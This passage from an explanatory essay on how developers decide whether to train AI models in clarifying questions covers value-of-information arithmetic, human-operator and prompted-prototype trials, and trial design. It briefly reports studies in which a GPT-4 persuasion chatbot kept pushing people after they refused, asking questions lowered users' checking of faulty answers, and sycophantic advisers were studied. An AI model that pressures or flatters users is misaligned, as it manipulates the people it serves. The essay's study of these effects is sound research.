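If training succeeds, the assistant solves 500,000 more problems (0.20 × 0.5 × 5 million), worth $2.5 million. Allowing for the chance of failure reduces this to $2 million, and subtracting the costs leaves an expected gain of $1 million.

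The surviving share is usually the hardest term to estimate in advance. It was roughly a third for one version of the physics tutor ITSPOKE and slightly above 1 for LearnLM on second attempts. Here a rough estimate is enough, because training is worthwhile at any share above 0.25. The estimate should use only successful training attempts, or the formula counts failures twice. The number of uses should include only conversations like those in the trial, since someone asking about a bill gains nothing from questions about a router.

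Training a behaviour can harm other behaviours. For example, the assistant may start asking a question before giving the shop's opening hours. The new behaviour can also do harm in the conversations it is supposed to improve. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would arrive after the deadline.

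| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied but checked less. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. The assistant's answers also fitted their preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

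Suppose a developer judges that accepting a faulty answer does five times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. Asking questions then does more harm than good if over 19 percent of answers are faulty, since 15 × 0.81 is about 13 × 5 × 0.19. Zheng and colleagues kept the number of mistakes the same, but a real assistant might make fewer after asking.

### What the study is worth

Before a trial, the developer doesn't know that the headroom is 20 points. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that it is, and a 70 percent chance that the questions don't help at all. The payoff is $2 million if the behaviour helps, and training costs $1 million in total. Training without a trial has an expected value of 0.3 × $2 million − $1 million, or −$400,000, so the developer would not train.

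Now suppose that a study would detect a useful behaviour 80 percent of the time (its sensitivity) and would wrongly favour a useless one 10 percent of the time (its false-positive rate):

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour helps (30%) | 24% | 6% |
| Behaviour does not help (70%) | 7% | 63% |

1. The result is positive 31 percent of the time (24 + 7). The chance that the behaviour helps is then 24 ÷ 31, or 77 percent, and training has an expected value of 548.
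2. The result is negative 69 percent of the time. The chance that the behaviour helps is then only 9 percent. Training would lose 826 on average, so the developer doesn't train and the value is zero.
3. The whole plan is worth 0.31 × 548, or 170.

Without the study, the developer would get nothing, so the study is worth running if it costs less than 170. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives the general rule that data is worth collecting only if its expected value exceeds its cost. A study that was never wrong would be worth 300 (0.3 × 1,000). This is the value of perfect information, the most that any study of the question could be worth (*Value of Information*, 2017).

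All the value in this example comes from positive results, because after a negative one the developer still wouldn't train the behaviour. *Beyond expected values* (2023) also calculates separate values for positive and negative test results, for conservationists deciding how to protect frogs from disease. If the developer had already planned to train, only a negative result would save them money.

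The value also depends on how sure the developer is beforehand:

| Chance that the behaviour helps | Best choice without a study | Value of that choice | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do not train | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | Do not train | 0 | 170 |
| 50% | Either | 0 | 350 |
| 70% | Train | 400 | 130 |
| 90% | Train | 800 | 0 |

The study can't change the decision if the starting chance is 10 or 90 percent. At 10 percent, even a positive result would leave the chance below one half, which is too low to justify training, and at 90 percent the developer would train even after a negative result.

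Poor design makes a study less valuable. If the behaviour has a 30 percent chance of helping, unskilled operators who lower the study's sensitivity to 50 percent reduce its value from 170 to 80. If operators have privileged information that raises the false-positive rate to 30 percent, the study's value falls to 30.

### Language models as operators

A developer can often replace the operator with a prompted prototype, an existing model that is instructed, rather than trained, to show the behaviour. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On LLM Wizards* by having GPT-4 play a chatbot that persuades people to do things such as buy an electric car.

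In the first study, GPT-4 also played the users, so that no person would see a harmful message. Software detected almost no toxic language in 131 conversations, but the chatbot's messages became more repetitive and harder to read as the conversation went on. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between its successive messages rose from 0.53 in the first third of the conversation to 0.66 in the last. Raising a setting that varies the model's wording reduced the repetition, but at the highest level many messages were nearly unreadable.

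Fang and colleagues chose the settings that had worked best and had 56 people talk to the chatbot about electric cars. These conversations were less repetitive, and people rated their quality 4.42 out of 5. But two experts who read a sample found faults the software had missed. The chatbot kept pushing after people clearly refused, and never suggested a compromise such as leasing. It assumed people could charge a car at home overnight, and showed little sympathy when they said they couldn't afford one. Many participants guessed it was a bot because it typed so fast.

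Simulated users were therefore a poor guide to how the chatbot would treat real ones. They exaggerated the repetition and did not reveal the pushiness. Fang and colleagues used no human operators, so their study does not show whether a person with the same instructions would have been less pushy. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one will probably fail in different ways.

Other researchers have compared models and people directly. In *Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024), 33 patients at a walk-in clinic described their problem to a chatbot that was either a language model or a medical professional posing as one. Patients received both equally well, but a study this small could have missed a moderate difference. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) summarises a dermatology study in which people exchanged more messages with hidden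 dermatologists than with a model, and answered more of the dermatologists' questions.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, added a control group that got no advice. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, those outside the control group talked to either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. They rated the model as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between the groups, at £25.80 with the model, £28.30 with a person and £30.40 with no advice.

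A developer who compared only ratings would have overestimated how much the model's advice mattered. However, the trial is a poor test of how well people can advise at their best, because the human advisers had no training and wrote only 65 words per conversation, compared with the model's 525. More than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human, although the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone.

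A prompted prototype is the better test if a current model can perform the behaviour reasonably well. It can serve thousands of users at normal speed, and a gain shows that at least one real system can produce the benefit. A human operator is more useful if the model performs the behaviour badly, as GPT-4 did in debates, because a null result from the prototype would then be weak evidence against the behaviour. Operators can also reveal gaps in the specification.

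### A trial with three conditions

Researchers led by Rory Sayres at Google have used both kinds of test alongside a control condition. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), they showed 2,345 people photographs of skin problems and asked them to imagine the problems were their own. The control group could use ordinary tools such as web search, a second group used an AI app, and a third used the same app with dermatologists' diagnoses in place of the AI's. AMJ's *AI Skin Conditions Tool Improves Recognition* reports that people with the AI were much more likely than the control group to name a condition, but that such tools may not yet fully help people decide what to do next.

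A similar trial of clarifying questions needs a few changes, because the operator and the model have to respond to what each user writes.

When a user writes about slow internet, an operator and a prompted model both read the message, and each either drafts a question or decides to give advice immediately. Software then randomly selects one of three conditions: follow the operator's choice, follow the model's choice, or give advice without asking a question. The same model writes the advice in all three conditions, and every user waits equally long for the first reply. The developer can also compare the operator's and the model's drafts for every message.

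The trial uses real customers with real faults, one conversation each. Each customer is told that an AI assistant is replying and that staff may read and guide the conversation. With the figures in the first table, training breaks even at a headroom of 10 percentage points, so the trial should be able to detect a rise from 70 to 80 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that rise requires about 360 customers per condition, including an allowance for differences between operators (the design effect).

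Ten technicians act as the operators. They practise with the written specification until they stop improving, and they see only what the model sees. At ten minutes each, 1,080 conversations take 180 hours in total, which should cost far less than the $170,000 the study is worth.

The main outcome is whether the connection works the next day, as judged by someone who doesn't know which condition the user was in. A technician also checks the advice, so the developer can count how often users followed bad advice. Satisfaction is a secondary outcome.

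A month later, the developer checks whether the fault has returned and whether the customer had to call again. For advice on careers or relationships, the delayed outcome may be the only one that matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on such matters after a 20-minute conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows that a longer trial is practical. Researchers assigned 1,400 adults to one of three AI advisers or to no AI, and those with an adviser had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers analysed participants by assigned group. A trial of clarifying questions should do the same, because users who leave when the assistant asks a question are part of the result.

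**Stopping rule.** If the developer checked the results every day and stopped when they looked good, lucky results would look real. The developer should instead plan a single check halfway through, and compare the expected value of deciding now with that of deciding after the remaining users have taken part. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (2021) defines the value of continuing a medical trial as the difference between the two. The developer should stop if this difference is less than the cost of continuing, or if the questions are clearly harming users.

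The developer should write down in advance what each pattern of results would lead them to do:

| Operator compared with control | Prompted model compared with control | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | Similar gain | The model can already do this | Release the prompted version |
| Large gain | Little or no gain | The questions help, but the model asks them badly | Improve the prompt, then train if the formula still favours it |
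| Little or no gain | Large gain | The operators lacked skill, or the model noticed something they missed | Compare the drafts, and release the prompted version if the gain lasts |
| No gain | No gain | These questions probably don't help these users | Check whether other questions would, then drop the idea |
| More satisfaction, but no more problems solved | Same | Users like being asked | Do not train for this purpose |

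If users follow more bad advice in either condition with questions, the developer should subtract that harm before using the table.

The value of training also depends on how much of the gain prompting already achieves. Suppose the operators gain 20 points over control and the prompted model gains 15. Training with a surviving share of 0.9 would gain 18 points, only 3 more than prompting. With the earlier figures, those 3 points are worth $600,000 after allowing for failure, which is less than the $1 million cost. The developer should release the prompted version instead of training, even though the headroom is large.

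### When training is cheap

Training some behaviours now takes so few resources that a developer may prefer to train a model and test that. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask better questions before it writes instructions for an image generator. They value a question by how much its answer improves the best available choice on average, much as a developer values a study. They removed details from 290 written descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user, so training required no conversations with real people. In simulated conversations with a fixed number of questions, the model recovered 78 percent of the missing details after training, up from 28 percent before.

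The training also worked with people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph, and the trained model's final descriptions improved about twice as much on their first attempts as the untrained model's did. Participants answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained model, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one. On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a trained model of about the same size matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions.

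The earlier calculation supports the objection. If training costs 50 instead of 1,000, a developer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a payoff of 2,000 should train without a study. Even after a negative result, there would be a 9 percent chance that the behaviour helps. That chance is worth 174 on average, which is more than the cost of training, so the study could not change the decision.

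The developer still needs a trial with real users and a control condition to decide whether to release the trained model. M R and colleagues compared two models that both asked questions, so their trial does not measure how much better people did than they would have with no questions. Their simulated users did not predict how people would behave. When the model could choose how many questions to ask, training made it ask more in simulation, but real users, who could stop at any time, chose to answer fewer. A reward for recovered details would also not capture the drop in checking that Zheng and colleagues found.

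Google's experience with a health assistant shows that a model can learn a behaviour that then fails with users. Sayres and colleagues tested a model tuned to ask about people's symptoms and circumstances, but only one of ten participants directly answered its questions. The questions were buried in long replies, and some participants thought they were rhetorical. The team then moved the questions to a separate column from the answer. In a later comparison, 130 people found the new version more helpful than an ordinary model, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The comparison measured people's opinions, not their health, and the two versions differed in layout as well as in the questions.

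For a narrow behaviour with a clear reward, it makes sense to skip the human-run condition at first and test a trained model instead of a prompted one. If the trained model helps users more than the control does, the developer may never need an operator. If it doesn't, the cause could be the behaviour, the reward or the training, and a few hundred conversations with skilled operators would help to identify which. Operators are also worth having from the start if nobody can write a good reward, as with advice about whether to change careers. The same is true if the behaviour has to go into a large general assistant, because retraining the assistant and retesting everything else it does may take far more work than training a small separate model.
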